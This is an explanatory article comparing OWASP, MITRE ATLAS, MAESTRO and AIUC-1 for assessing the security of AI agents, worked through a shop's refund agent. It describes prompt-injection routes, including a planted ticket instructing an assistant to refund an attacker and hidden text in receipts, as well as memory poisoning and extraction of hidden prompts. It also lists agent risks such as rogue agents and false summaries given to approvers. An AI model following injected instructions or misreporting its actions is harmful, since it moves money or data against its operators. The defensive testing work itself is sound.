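# OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, MAESTRO and AIUC-1 compared as methods for assessing the security of AI systems

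## What the four frameworks are and what a security assessment needs

Security teams commonly use four different kinds of guidance to assess AI systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, publishes ranked lists of risks, along with guides to testing and scoring. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI. MAESTRO is a procedure for working out what could go wrong in an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. AIUC-1 is a standard against which an auditor can certify such an agent. The publishers revised all four during 2026, so a count or ranking is hard to interpret without its version and date.

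An assessor might have two weeks to assess an online shop's support agent, which reads customers' emails, looks up the returns policy and pays refunds. OWASP has two relevant lists of ten risks each. The security executive Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Huang (2025) lists about 50 threats in the first statement of MAESTRO, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a single joint project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. Working through all of this could use up the two weeks before anyone had attacked the agent once, so the assessor has to know what each framework is for.

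### Who publishes each framework

Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* describes OWASP's "Top 10" lists as community lists of the most common security issues in a field, meant to help developers write safe code. Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, drafted the list for large language models (LLMs) by himself over a weekend in spring 2023, because no comprehensive resource on their vulnerabilities existed. The project formally began that May, and OWASP counted more than 600 contributing experts by early 2024. Volunteers do the research, and OWASP releases it under open licences. In March 2025 the project, which had grown well beyond one list, became the GenAI Security Project and gained flagship status, a promotion that OWASP (2025) describes as rare and that requires a vote of its global board. In December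 2025 OWASP released a separate list for agents, intended for builders, defenders and decision-makers.

ATLAS first appeared in October 2020, before ChatGPT, as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced the matrix as a joint release with MITRE for security analysts, with contributions from 11 organisations. It took its present name, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, in spring 2021, according to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers behave in conventional computer networks. Some entries come from real attacks and others, as MITRE (2023) explains, from demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system as an adversary would, within agreed limits. An entry in ATLAS is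 therefore good evidence that an attack is possible, but weaker evidence that criminals have used it.

Ken Huang published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in February 2025 for security engineers, AI researchers and developers. It appeared on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit whose AI safety working groups he co-chairs. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace where users interact with agents, and sets out six steps. The assessor breaks the system down by layer, looks for threats within each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, assesses likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and then implements and monitors them. The procedure leaves so much to the assessors' judgment that two teams could follow the same steps and find different threats.

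AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million of seed funding and a plan to combine a standard, audits and liability cover for agents. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared the standard to SOC 2, the audit report on security controls that corporate customers often request from software suppliers. Companies that sell or run agents apply for the certificate, and their customers are its main readers. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says that certification requires quarterly red teaming and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. Zeltser objects that one company writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the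 insurance. AIUC's founders answer that AIUC itself would bear the losses on certified agents. This answer is partly convincing, though presumably only for harms that the policies cover.

The four frameworks are connected through their sources and contributors, so when all four identify the same risk, an assessor should count that as less than four separate confirmations. Goldman names ATLAS among the sources that AIUC-1 draws together, and both MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance contribute to the standard. Huang was a core contributor to OWASP's list for language models. The publishers do still find fault with one another's coverage. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a table that maps its agent risks to AIUC-1's controls, identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or wider requirements.

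### The basic concepts

An agent's output, unlike a plain chatbot's, has effects outside the conversation. When a customer complains, for example, a shop's agent finds the order, checks it against the returns policy and refunds the customer. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model produces and ordinary software executes, such as a request to refund £40 on a particular order. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, distinguishes the agent from the agentic system, which also includes the surrounding prompts, data, permissions, human overseers and deployment environment. A security assessment should usually cover the wider system.

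Three other parts matter because each adds text to the model's context, the material it uses to produce its next output. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents from a document store and adds them to the context before the model answers, as when the shop's software retrieves the returns policy for a question about shoes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common protocol for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources. The shop might use it to connect the agent to a courier's tracking service. Agent memory is information the system saves in one session and loads in a later one, such as a note that a customer prefers vouchers to cash.

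Prompt injection is text or other content that a model reads as data but follows as instructions. In the direct form, the attacker talks to the model, as when a customer types that the refund limit no longer applies and the agent pays the refund. In the indirect form, the instruction arrives through a document, web page or tool result, such as an invisible line in a PDF receipt telling the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. The person whose request sets off an indirect injection may be innocent and may never see the injected text.

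Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Huang gives the example of a self-driving car that misidentifies stop signs because someone tampered with its training set. In the shop, an attacker might plant false support records that teach a future model to give refunds without a receipt. An attacker can also poison stored material that a model only consults, such as a RAG store or an agent's memory, and the damage can then appear without retraining. Model extraction means copying a model through its ordinary interface, as when a competitor sends a very large number of questions and trains an imitation on the answers.

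A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, how it could happen and how much it would matter. The shop's threat model would include the line "a receipt with hidden text could cause a payment to a stranger, up to the refund limit". A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects such a failure, such as a rule that a person must approve any refund above £100. In an audit, an independent examiner checks evidence against stated criteria. An auditor of the refund rule would inspect its configuration, the payment logs and the results of attempts to get round it.

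### Why ordinary application security does not suffice

Conventional security work still applies to AI systems. The shop's agent runs on servers, depends on software libraries and holds passwords, and attackers can target all of these in familiar ways. Cunningham and Dotter call traditional cybersecurity models essential. But a language-model agent has three properties that conventional methods mostly do not account for.

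A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. A programmer who writes a database query can send the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never executes the text, but a language model has no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions, the customer's email, the returns policy and the courier's reply all reach it together. Developers can label the parts and train the model to favour their own instructions, but the labels only influence its behaviour and do not guarantee it. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide, traces the injection entries in several OWASP lists to the same root cause, which is that a system treats untrusted data as instructions. An assessor therefore has to count every source of text as a possible source of commands. It is also prudent to assume that some injection will succeed, so limiting what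 an injected command can do is as important as filtering the input.

Behaviour also varies between runs, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that the system is secure. The same email can produce a refusal one day and a refund the next, because the software usually picks the model's words with some randomness and because the surrounding context changes. If an injection works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, one test misses the flaw 98% of the time and 50 tests all miss it about 36% of the time. An assessor needs roughly 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker who can send emails for free will eventually succeed. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attacks of a stated kind that achieve their stated goal, instead of a simple pass.

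Finally, an agent acts with delegated permissions. If a hidden instruction leads the shop's agent to pay a stranger, the request passes every login check and comes from an account with the right to make it. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, cite an incident in which Amazon Q, a coding assistant, produced destructive results with legitimate tools. Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination, as when an agent reads a customer record and then emails it to the wrong person. AIUC therefore recommends monitoring the sequence of actions as well as the final output, and argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether the deployed system is under proper control. Human review may come late. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says an agent typically goes through hundreds of decision cycles before a person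 sees the result, but he gives no measurement for the figure and works for Schellman, a firm that audits against AIUC-1.

It is less clear whether these properties call for new methods of threat modelling. The best-known older method is Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang grants that STRIDE is a solid foundation but says that it lacks the scope for poisoned data, attacks on models and autonomous behaviour. Poisoned data does seem to be a form of tampering, but Huang's practical point still holds, because a team new to AI will not think of poisoned training data when it sees the word "tampering".

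### The five jobs of an assessment

An assessment comes down to five jobs: describe the system, find threats, rank them, test them, and give evidence to someone else.

The description defines the system under assessment. AIUC would include the model and its version, the prompts, retrieval sources, memory, tools, credentials, any sub-agents, the points of human approval, and the limits on money and volume. This detail matters because a finding about one configuration may not hold for another. Zeltser warns buyers that a certificate with a scope as vague as "the agent" usually will not cover what they use.

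Finding threats means tracing the routes by which an attacker could cause harm, and ranking them means judging how likely and how damaging each route is in the system being assessed. A published ranking is of limited help because the same attack can do different damage in different systems. Prompt injection may make a chatbot with no tools give an embarrassing answer, but it can make the shop's agent move money. Testing then replaces some of that judgement with observation, provided the tester defines a successful attack beforehand.

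The evidence is for people who did not take part in the assessment, such as a customer, an insurer, a regulator or the company's own board. A hypothetical example from AIUC, also about refunds, shows how this job depends on the other four. The risk is that an agent pays an unauthorised refund or invokes the wrong payment tool. The control restricts the agent to approved tools and set transaction limits, and the configuration and records of tool calls show that the control exists. An independent tester then attempts unauthorised actions. The final report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The institution that deploys the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable.

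The table shows which of these jobs each framework is designed to do. The OWASP row covers its guides as well as its lists.

| Framework | Describe the system | Find threats | Rank them | Test them | Give evidence to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Partly, through a threat-modelling guide | Yes | Yes, for applications in general | Yes, through a red-teaming guide | Little beyond shared names for findings |
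| ATLAS | No | Yes | Partly, by maturity of technique | Partly, through attack playbooks | Little beyond shared names and past cases |
| MAESTRO | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the system at hand | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Partly, when the parties set the scope | Partly, from a fixed set of risks | No | Yes | Yes |

Several cells are judgement calls. The maturity filter that Cunningham and Dotter describe helps users separate emerging techniques from established ones. This is useful for setting priorities, but the filter doesn't account for what a technique would cost a particular company. Their attack playbooks began with prompt injection against company chatbots, a small part of the catalogue. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends ATLAS to support threat modelling and complement frameworks of controls. That fits the "No" for ATLAS in the first column, because someone else has to describe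 the system. Huang lists red teaming as one of several mitigations but gives no test procedure. AIUC-1 gets only a "Partly" for finding threats because its auditors start from existing requirements, and an agent with an unusual tool or source of text may have a weakness that none of those requirements covers.

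## OWASP's ranked lists of risks for language-model applications and agents

OWASP maintains two lists that an assessor of the shop's support agent would need. The LLM Top 10 covers applications built on a large language model, and the Agentic Top 10 covers systems in which the model takes actions. OWASP (2026) dates the current LLM edition to 3 August 2026, and the agent list came out in December 2025. Each entry is a risk category (a named class of failure) with a description, example attacks and suggested mitigations.

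### The ten entries of August 2026

The 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 keeps the ten categories of the 2025 edition but renames and widens one of them. Only the first two categories kept their positions in the ranking.

| 2026 number | Risk category | 2025 position | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
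| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Personal, confidential or proprietary data that leaves through an unauthorised channel |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | 3 | Models, datasets, software packages and other components from third parties |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Tampering with the data or training that shapes a model |
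| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that exhausts a service or a budget, or lets someone copy the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | 9 | False or unsupported output credible enough for people or software to act on |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Extraction of instructions, tool descriptions and other text not meant for users |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search layer behind RAG and agent memory |
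| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Model output that other software uses without checking it |

Press accounts disagree about this order. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts poisoning fourth, output handling sixth and Unbounded Consumption tenth, but the article's text has output handling falling to tenth and Unbounded Consumption rising four places. The order given here matches those in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* and in SC Media, which published its account in partnership with OWASP. It also matches the list in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, which Eric (2026) compiled from OWASP's own PDF for a Taiwanese technical site.

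OWASP numbers the risks by rank, so the same code can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition but means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset mapped to the 2025 list, records codes such as "LLM06" without a year. A team that read those codes against the current list would mistake Excessive Agency for Unbounded Consumption. Eric found that OWASP's landing page was out of date on 12 August, still presenting the 2025 list as the latest. An assessment report should therefore include the year in each code, as in LLM06:2026.

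### How one attack passes through several entries

The ten categories overlap, and a single attack often involves three or four of them. OWASP's document includes a diagram of three concentric rings. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the outer ring as the ways into a system, the middle ring as the weaknesses that amplify an attack, and the centre as the resulting harms.

Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning make up the outer ring. OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include input from legitimate users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so a customer who confuses the agent by accident counts. The 2026 edition adds instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that persist between sessions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that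 sells security testing, explains that an instruction saved to memory or to a RAG store affects every later session that reads it. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), from a Japanese IT company, quotes another of OWASP's examples, in which an attacker plants text in a channel that is open to outsiders but that the system trusts, such as a support ticket. A user's model then acts on the text with the user's greater permissions. The shop's agent is exposed to this attack because it reads emails from anyone and can pay refunds.

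Supply Chain covers what developers bring in from outside. SC Media lists third-party models, training data, model files and adapters (small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour). An attacker can tamper with any of these or substitute a malicious copy. Connectors are also a risk. DCOD cites an unofficial email package for MCP that secretly copied the messages of about 300 organisations. Poisoning can happen in pre-training, in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or when a system processes documents for later search. The 2026 entry now explicitly includes subverted fine-tuning.

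Excessive Agency, the best known of the four amplifiers, has three causes. The shop's agent would have too many functions if it could delete customer records, too many permissions if it could refund any order instead of only the one under discussion, and too much autonomy if it could pay £900 without a person's approval. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defined the category by damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused that output. An assessor can therefore record a finding without showing that anyone has attacked the agent.

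Hidden Context Exposure replaced System Prompt Leakage because the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, is only part of the context hidden from users. That context may also include descriptions of tools and their parameters, and policy text the system has retrieved. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it, to keep passwords out of it, and not to rely on it alone to enforce permissions. For example, a hidden line telling the shop's agent to refuse refunds above £100 is a poor control, because an attacker who extracts it learns both the limit and the wording to argue against. Invicti reports that severity ranges from informational to critical.

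Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers flaws in systems that search by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and a RAG system finds relevant documents by comparing these lists. An attacker can plant documents that the search will favour. In a service that several companies share, one customer may be able to infer what another customer's documents contain, even when the login system works properly. DCOD adds that attackers can reconstruct the original text from stored embeddings, so a leak of an unencrypted embedding database may expose the documents too.

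Improper Output Handling is the fourth amplifier. If the shop's website displays the agent's reply without checking it, code in the reply may run in the customer's browser. The 2026 entry also covers command-line terminals that execute control characters in a model's output, and displays that automatically fetch any image the output links to. An attacker could have the agent write an image link containing a customer's address, and the customer's browser would then send the address to the attacker's server. The category fell from fifth to tenth even though its scope grew. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, attributes the fall to the greater urgency of other risks on the list and does not think output handling has become safe.

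The central harms are disclosure, consumption and misinformation. Disclosure is the most familiar, because companies already have duties to protect personal data. OWASP now frames Unbounded Consumption around requests that take little effort to send but trigger expensive work. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request to an agent can become dozens or hundreds of operations through extended reasoning, repeated tool calls and retries. A limit on messages per minute would not prevent this, so the shop would also need limits on spending, steps per task and tool calls.

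Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as calling misinformation a system-level failure, since model output now drives tool calls, code and authorisations. Misinformation once looked mainly like a problem of users trusting fluent text too readily. If the shop's agent wrongly concludes that a courier lost a parcel, it may pay a refund with no attacker involved, so a tester who only simulates attacks would miss the failure.

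The rings are a simplification. Eric notes that OWASP draws the amplifiers with dashed borders because they can belong to more than one ring, and that some supply-chain attacks cause harm directly. He also sorted the entries by where a defence would apply. Six of the ten (LLM01, 02, 03, 08, 09 and 10) can be reduced by measures applied while the system handles a request, such as tight permissions and checks on output. Supply Chain and Poisoning require control over where models and data come from, while Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation require budgets and verification. An assessor who spends two weeks sending hostile messages to the live agent will therefore learn little about the other four.

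The OWASP leaders' main design advice is therefore to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit what happens once someone has fooled it. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection first seemed comparable to SQL injection, an old flaw in database software that careful programmers can largely avoid. He now regards prompt injection as unavoidable. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth supports the advice because permissions can be fixed rules even though the model's behaviour is probabilistic.

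Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agrees in principle but expects security teams to respond by piling up approval steps. He argues that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on each run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would focus instead on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. His objection has some force where harm comes from a combination of permitted steps, but much less against a control such as a refund cap, which holds however the agent arrived at the request.

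### How votes and incidents produce the ranking

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP gave the practitioners' vote about 75% of the weight and a record of incidents the other 25%. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort them into categories, but 1,075 incidents (about 14%) had too little detail to sort and were left out, leaving 6,639. If vague reports are more common for some risks than for others, leaving them out biases the incident ranking. Any errors the classifiers made also affect it.

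The leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The incident data has a quarter of the weight, which can still change an entry's rank. Suppose each risk gets a vote score and an incident score, both from 0 to 100, and the combined score is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents. The scale, the risks and all the scores below are invented.

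| Invented risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score | Place by vote | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 56 | 40 | 42 + 10 = 52 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 44 | 90 | 33 + 22.5 = 55.5 | 3 | 1 |

Risk C overtakes A although voters scored A 16 points higher. With these weights, a risk can make up a deficit in the vote only if its lead in the incident data is more than three times as large. C needed a lead of more than 48 points and had 70. No incident record could overturn a vote lead of more than about 33 points on this scale, so the incident data mostly reorders risks that voters scored fairly close together.

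Misinformation shows the effect in the real list. Voters placed it near the bottom, the incident record placed it near the top, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Unbounded Consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth, but Help Net Security attributes that to practitioners' growing worry about cost. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third with support from both sources. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, calls it the risk on which the experts' views and the incident record match most clearly. NTTデータ先端技術 notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text, and interprets the rise as a sign that a danger people had already described is now occurring.

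Prompt injection's first place is harder to reconcile with the stated weights, because raw incident data alone would have put it outside the top ten. If OWASP had averaged positions, ranking first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents would have given prompt injection a score of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk ranked second in both would have scored 2 and placed above it. Sensitive Information Disclosure may well have been such a risk, since Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on it. OWASP therefore probably combined scores instead of positions, and prompt injection probably had a very large lead in the vote.

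Another possibility is that the leaders' interpretation of the data affected the result. According to ReversingLabs, the leaders say that the weighting determined every final position. Invicti instead says that prompt injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count. The difference matters to anyone who wants to treat the order as a measurement, because if the leaders made allowances for prompt injection, its first place depends on whether their explanation is right.

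### Whether good defences explain the missing incidents

OWASP's explanation, which it calls the "defense effect", is that teams work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, because companies do filter inputs and limit what their agents can reach, and failed attacks are seldom recorded publicly.

But a low count could also come from how databases record failures. Vulnerability databases list flaws in identifiable products. If someone tricks the shop's own agent into paying a refund, there may be no product to list, and the shop has little reason to report it publicly. The shop may not even notice, because the payment came from an authorised account. Misinformation is easier to see because a person who acts on a wrong answer often finds out that it was wrong and can complain, and a database of AI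 harms is a natural place for that complaint to end up.

Classification could also cause prompt injections to be undercounted. OWASP's diagram puts prompt injection at the start of an attack and disclosure at the end. DCOD describes a case in which invisible characters in shared documents led Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a login code. A reader could reasonably classify it as Prompt Injection or as Sensitive Information Disclosure. If the original report focuses on what leaked, as breach reports tend to, a classifier that picks one category will probably choose disclosure.

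A ranking of risks also depends on which sources it draws from. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a collection separate from OWASP's, includes published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and red-team findings as incidents alongside real attacks. It also has one entry for each type of attack in garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses. It mostly excludes harms that involve only bias or unfairness. A ranking based on such a collection would partly reflect what researchers choose to demonstrate.

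Sensitive Information Disclosure offers a rough test. Practitioners ranked it second, and companies have spent heavily on protecting data for decades. If heavy spending kept incidents out of the record, disclosure incidents should be scarce too, but the category's incident ranking matched its vote. The recording explanation fits this better, because leaks of personal data are visible and the law often requires companies to report them. The comparison isn't decisive, since defences against injection might work better than defences against leaks. However, Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti, which accepts the defence effect, also describes injection through images and audio as mostly undefended.

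A version of OWASP's explanation could still be right if injections often fool a model but achieve nothing because the surrounding system limits the damage. The incident count cannot distinguish this from poor recording. Logs of attempted and successful injections from a sample of companies could, as could rereading the disclosure incidents to see how many began with an injection. Without that evidence, poor recording seems at least as likely as good defence to explain most of the gap. Either way, the low count is weak evidence that prompt injection is rare, and its first place in OWASP's ranking rests on expert judgement.

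The high count for misinformation, at least as OWASP's leaders describe the incident record, is evidence of how often it causes incidents, not of how much they cost. A hundred wrong answers may cost less than one stolen customer database. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from Mend.io, another security vendor, nevertheless takes the record to show that the most expensive failures involve no attacker.

### The Agentic Top 10 and where it takes over

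OWASP distinguishes between models that are components and models that are actors. A component produces text inside an application, and other software or a person decides what to do with that text. According to the leaders' account in Help Net Security, a model becomes an actor when it can call tools, keeps memory between sessions and has downstream effects. The Agentic Top 10 applies to actors.

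Mend.io turns this boundary into three questions. Can the component call tools or other systems? Does it keep information between sessions? What can it write to, and what depends on that? The shop's support agent calls a refund tool, stores customers' preferences and writes to the payment system, so it is an actor. A second tool that only drafts product descriptions for an editor would be a component, and the LLM list would be enough. A company can answer these questions only if it knows which AI components it has. Mend.io has a commercial interest in this point because it sells tools for finding them, but Keren Katz, who co-led the agent list, also warns that companies often do not realise agents are running in their environments.

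The ten entries of the Agentic Top 10 carry the prefix ASI, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Number | Risk category | What it covers | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes the objective the agent pursues | An email turns a refund check into an export of the customer list |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | The agent pays the same claim 40 times |
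| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits credentials that the agent holds or inherits | A customer uses the agent's staff login to see a stranger's order |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, connector or agent is malicious or compromised | The courier's MCP server starts to return hidden instructions |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run | A file attached to a complaint leads the agent to run a script on the server |
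| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False material persists and shapes later decisions | A saved note marks a fraudster as a trusted customer |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking their source or content | A forged message from a fraud-checking agent clears a payment |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems | A wrong delivery record sets off refunds, reorders and emails |
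| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems reliable | A manager approves a £900 refund after reading a false summary |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and continues to act | The agent pays doubtful claims because that closes complaints faster |

OWASP's own names for the risks vary slightly. In its December 2025 press release, OWASP (2025) uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking" for the risk listed as "Agent Goal Hijack". Referring to risks by number is safer, at least until a second edition changes the order.

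Several of these categories describe familiar weaknesses. Attackers often hijack an agent's goal through prompt injection, and tool misuse often results from Excessive Agency. The clearest additions are communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents, which all depend on systems that keep acting without a person reading each output. ASI09 is also useful because it includes the human approver in the attack surface. The shop may require a person to approve refunds above £100, but that control is weak if the approver sees only the agent's summary.

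More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the agent list over more than a year, and its review board included people from the American standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Ken Huang, who wrote MAESTRO, was among the contributors. OWASP introduced incident weighting only with the August 2026 edition of the LLM list, so the order of the agent risks appears to rest on judgement alone. ASI03's position above ASI07 is therefore not evidence that it is measurably worse.

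The LLM list also covers some risks of models that act, although the leaders describe the risk as moving to the agent list once a model becomes an actor. Its Excessive Agency entry assumes a model that can act, and both that entry and Unbounded Consumption refer readers to the agent list. The shop's agent still faces other risks on the LLM list because it retrieves documents, holds hidden instructions and produces output that a browser displays. Invicti therefore recommends using both lists for anything close to an agent. This gives the shop's assessor 20 entries with a good deal of duplication, and testing overlapping pairs together and recording both codes can save time.

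### What an assessor can take from a list

The most dependable benefit is a shared vocabulary, which matters most when the people who find a problem, fix it and pay for it work in different organisations. When the agent list was released, Bargury called it "a shared language of the major risks". If the shop's tester reports LLM10:2026, a developer at another company can look up what it means without knowing the shop's system. OWASP also maps the ten LLM risks to nine external schemes in an appendix.

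A list also sets a minimum scope for an assessment. For each entry, the assessor can record whether it applies, what evidence there is and what remains untested. This guards against overlooking risks. Before he opened the 2026 edition, Eric wrote down the three risks he thought most important. They matched four of OWASP's entries, but he had not thought of Supply Chain, Poisoning, Unbounded Consumption or Misinformation.

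Such a record needs more detail than ten ticks. OWASP added several new attacks to existing categories instead of creating new entries, so each category now covers more kinds of attack. For example, "LLM01 tested" would be true but misleading if the tester typed 200 hostile messages into the shop's chat window without trying images, attached documents, the courier's replies or stored memory.

A list of ten cannot cover every risk, and its cut-off reflects the format as much as the risks. Prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. A list written for thousands of applications also cannot include a weakness peculiar to one of them. For example, the shop may let customers change their email address through the agent shortly before a refund, and only someone who traces that process will see the fraud it permits.

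The same flaw does different damage in different systems, so a published ranking cannot set the shop's priorities either. If the shop's chat window automatically loads linked images, Improper Output Handling may deserve attention first, although OWASP ranks it last. A better way to choose may be to start from the centre of the ring diagram, since Eric points out that the defence runs outwards from there, in the opposite direction to the attack. The assessor would first decide which harm would be worst for the system, which for the shop is probably lost money or leaked addresses, and then look for the weaknesses that could lead to either.

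The lists also set no pass mark. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* states that neither is a compliance framework. OWASP sets no attack success rate below which an application counts as free of prompt injection, and the right threshold would depend on what a successful attack could do. One success in a thousand attempts may be tolerable for the tool that drafts product descriptions but intolerable for an agent that can pay out £900 each time. A supplier's claim to be "OWASP Top 10 compliant" therefore has no definite meaning, and a buyer should ask which edition and which entries it covers, what tests the supplier ran and what the results were. OWASP publishes separate guides to testing and scoring that help with the last two questions.

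## How OWASP's guides turn a list of risks into tests and scores

An entry in an OWASP Top 10 describes a way a system can fail, but an assessor cannot run it as a test because it gives no target, procedure, number of trials or pass criterion. OWASP leaves these details to separate documents, which are at different stages of maturity.

### Test cases in the AI Testing Guide

OWASP (2025) released version 1 of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025. The guide contains repeatable test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data layers. It covers trustworthiness, which is broader than security, so it also tests for bias, unexplainable outputs and drift (the decline of a model's performance over time). An assessor hired to test only security will therefore need just part of the guide.

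Each test case has its own code. In OWASP's repository, AITG-APP-01 covers prompt injection at the application layer and AITG-APP-02 covers indirect prompt injection, whereas the less precise LLM Top 10 puts both under LLM01. The guide also has chapters on threat modelling before the test cases, including one that maps OWASP's threats to parts of an architecture so that the assessor can decide which tests are relevant. The guide draws on the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10, so anyone who reports results against the 2026 edition has to convert the codes.

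### One injection from list entry to recorded result

Suppose the shop's agent uses RAG to search resolved support tickets as well as the returns policy, so that it can reuse old answers. An attacker opens a ticket about a late parcel and adds a line telling any assistant that reads it to refund the attacker's own order, 5512. Weeks later, another customer asks about a late parcel. The search finds the old ticket, and the agent may issue the refund to the attacker.

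The list entry, LLM01:2026, identifies this kind of failure as a risk to consider. AITG-APP-02 covers the narrower case of instructions that arrive through outside content. The assessor still has to supply the details of the shop's system. The record below and its numbers are hypothetical.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk and test case | LLM01:2026, indirect route; AITG-APP-02 |
| Target | A copy of the agent with the live model version, prompt, search settings and tools, but a dummy payment service |
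| Attack | Ten wordings of the planted instruction, each in its own resolved ticket |
| Procedure | Load one ticket, ask an ordinary question about a late parcel, read the log of tool calls, then reset the document store and memory |
| Trials | 20 for each wording, 200 in all, plus 200 with no planted ticket |
| Successful attack | The dummy service pays a refund on any order except the customer's own |
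| Pass criterion | No successful attack in the 200 trials |
| Result | The search returned the planted ticket 120 times, and the attack succeeded 9 times; no such refund occurred in the 200 clean runs |
| Verdict | Fail |

The tester checks the payment log because the agent's reply is unreliable evidence. The agent could answer the customer politely while paying the attacker, or say it issued a refund when it hadn't. The clean runs show that the agent does not make such payments without an attack.

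The attack success rate is 9 out of 200, or 4.5%. But the agent saw the instruction in only 120 runs, and in those runs the rate was 7.5%. The higher figure is probably a better estimate of how often a patient attacker would succeed, since they can reword the ticket until it matches the questions customers ask most. The tester should also report the results for each wording, because all nine successes may have come from one or two of them.

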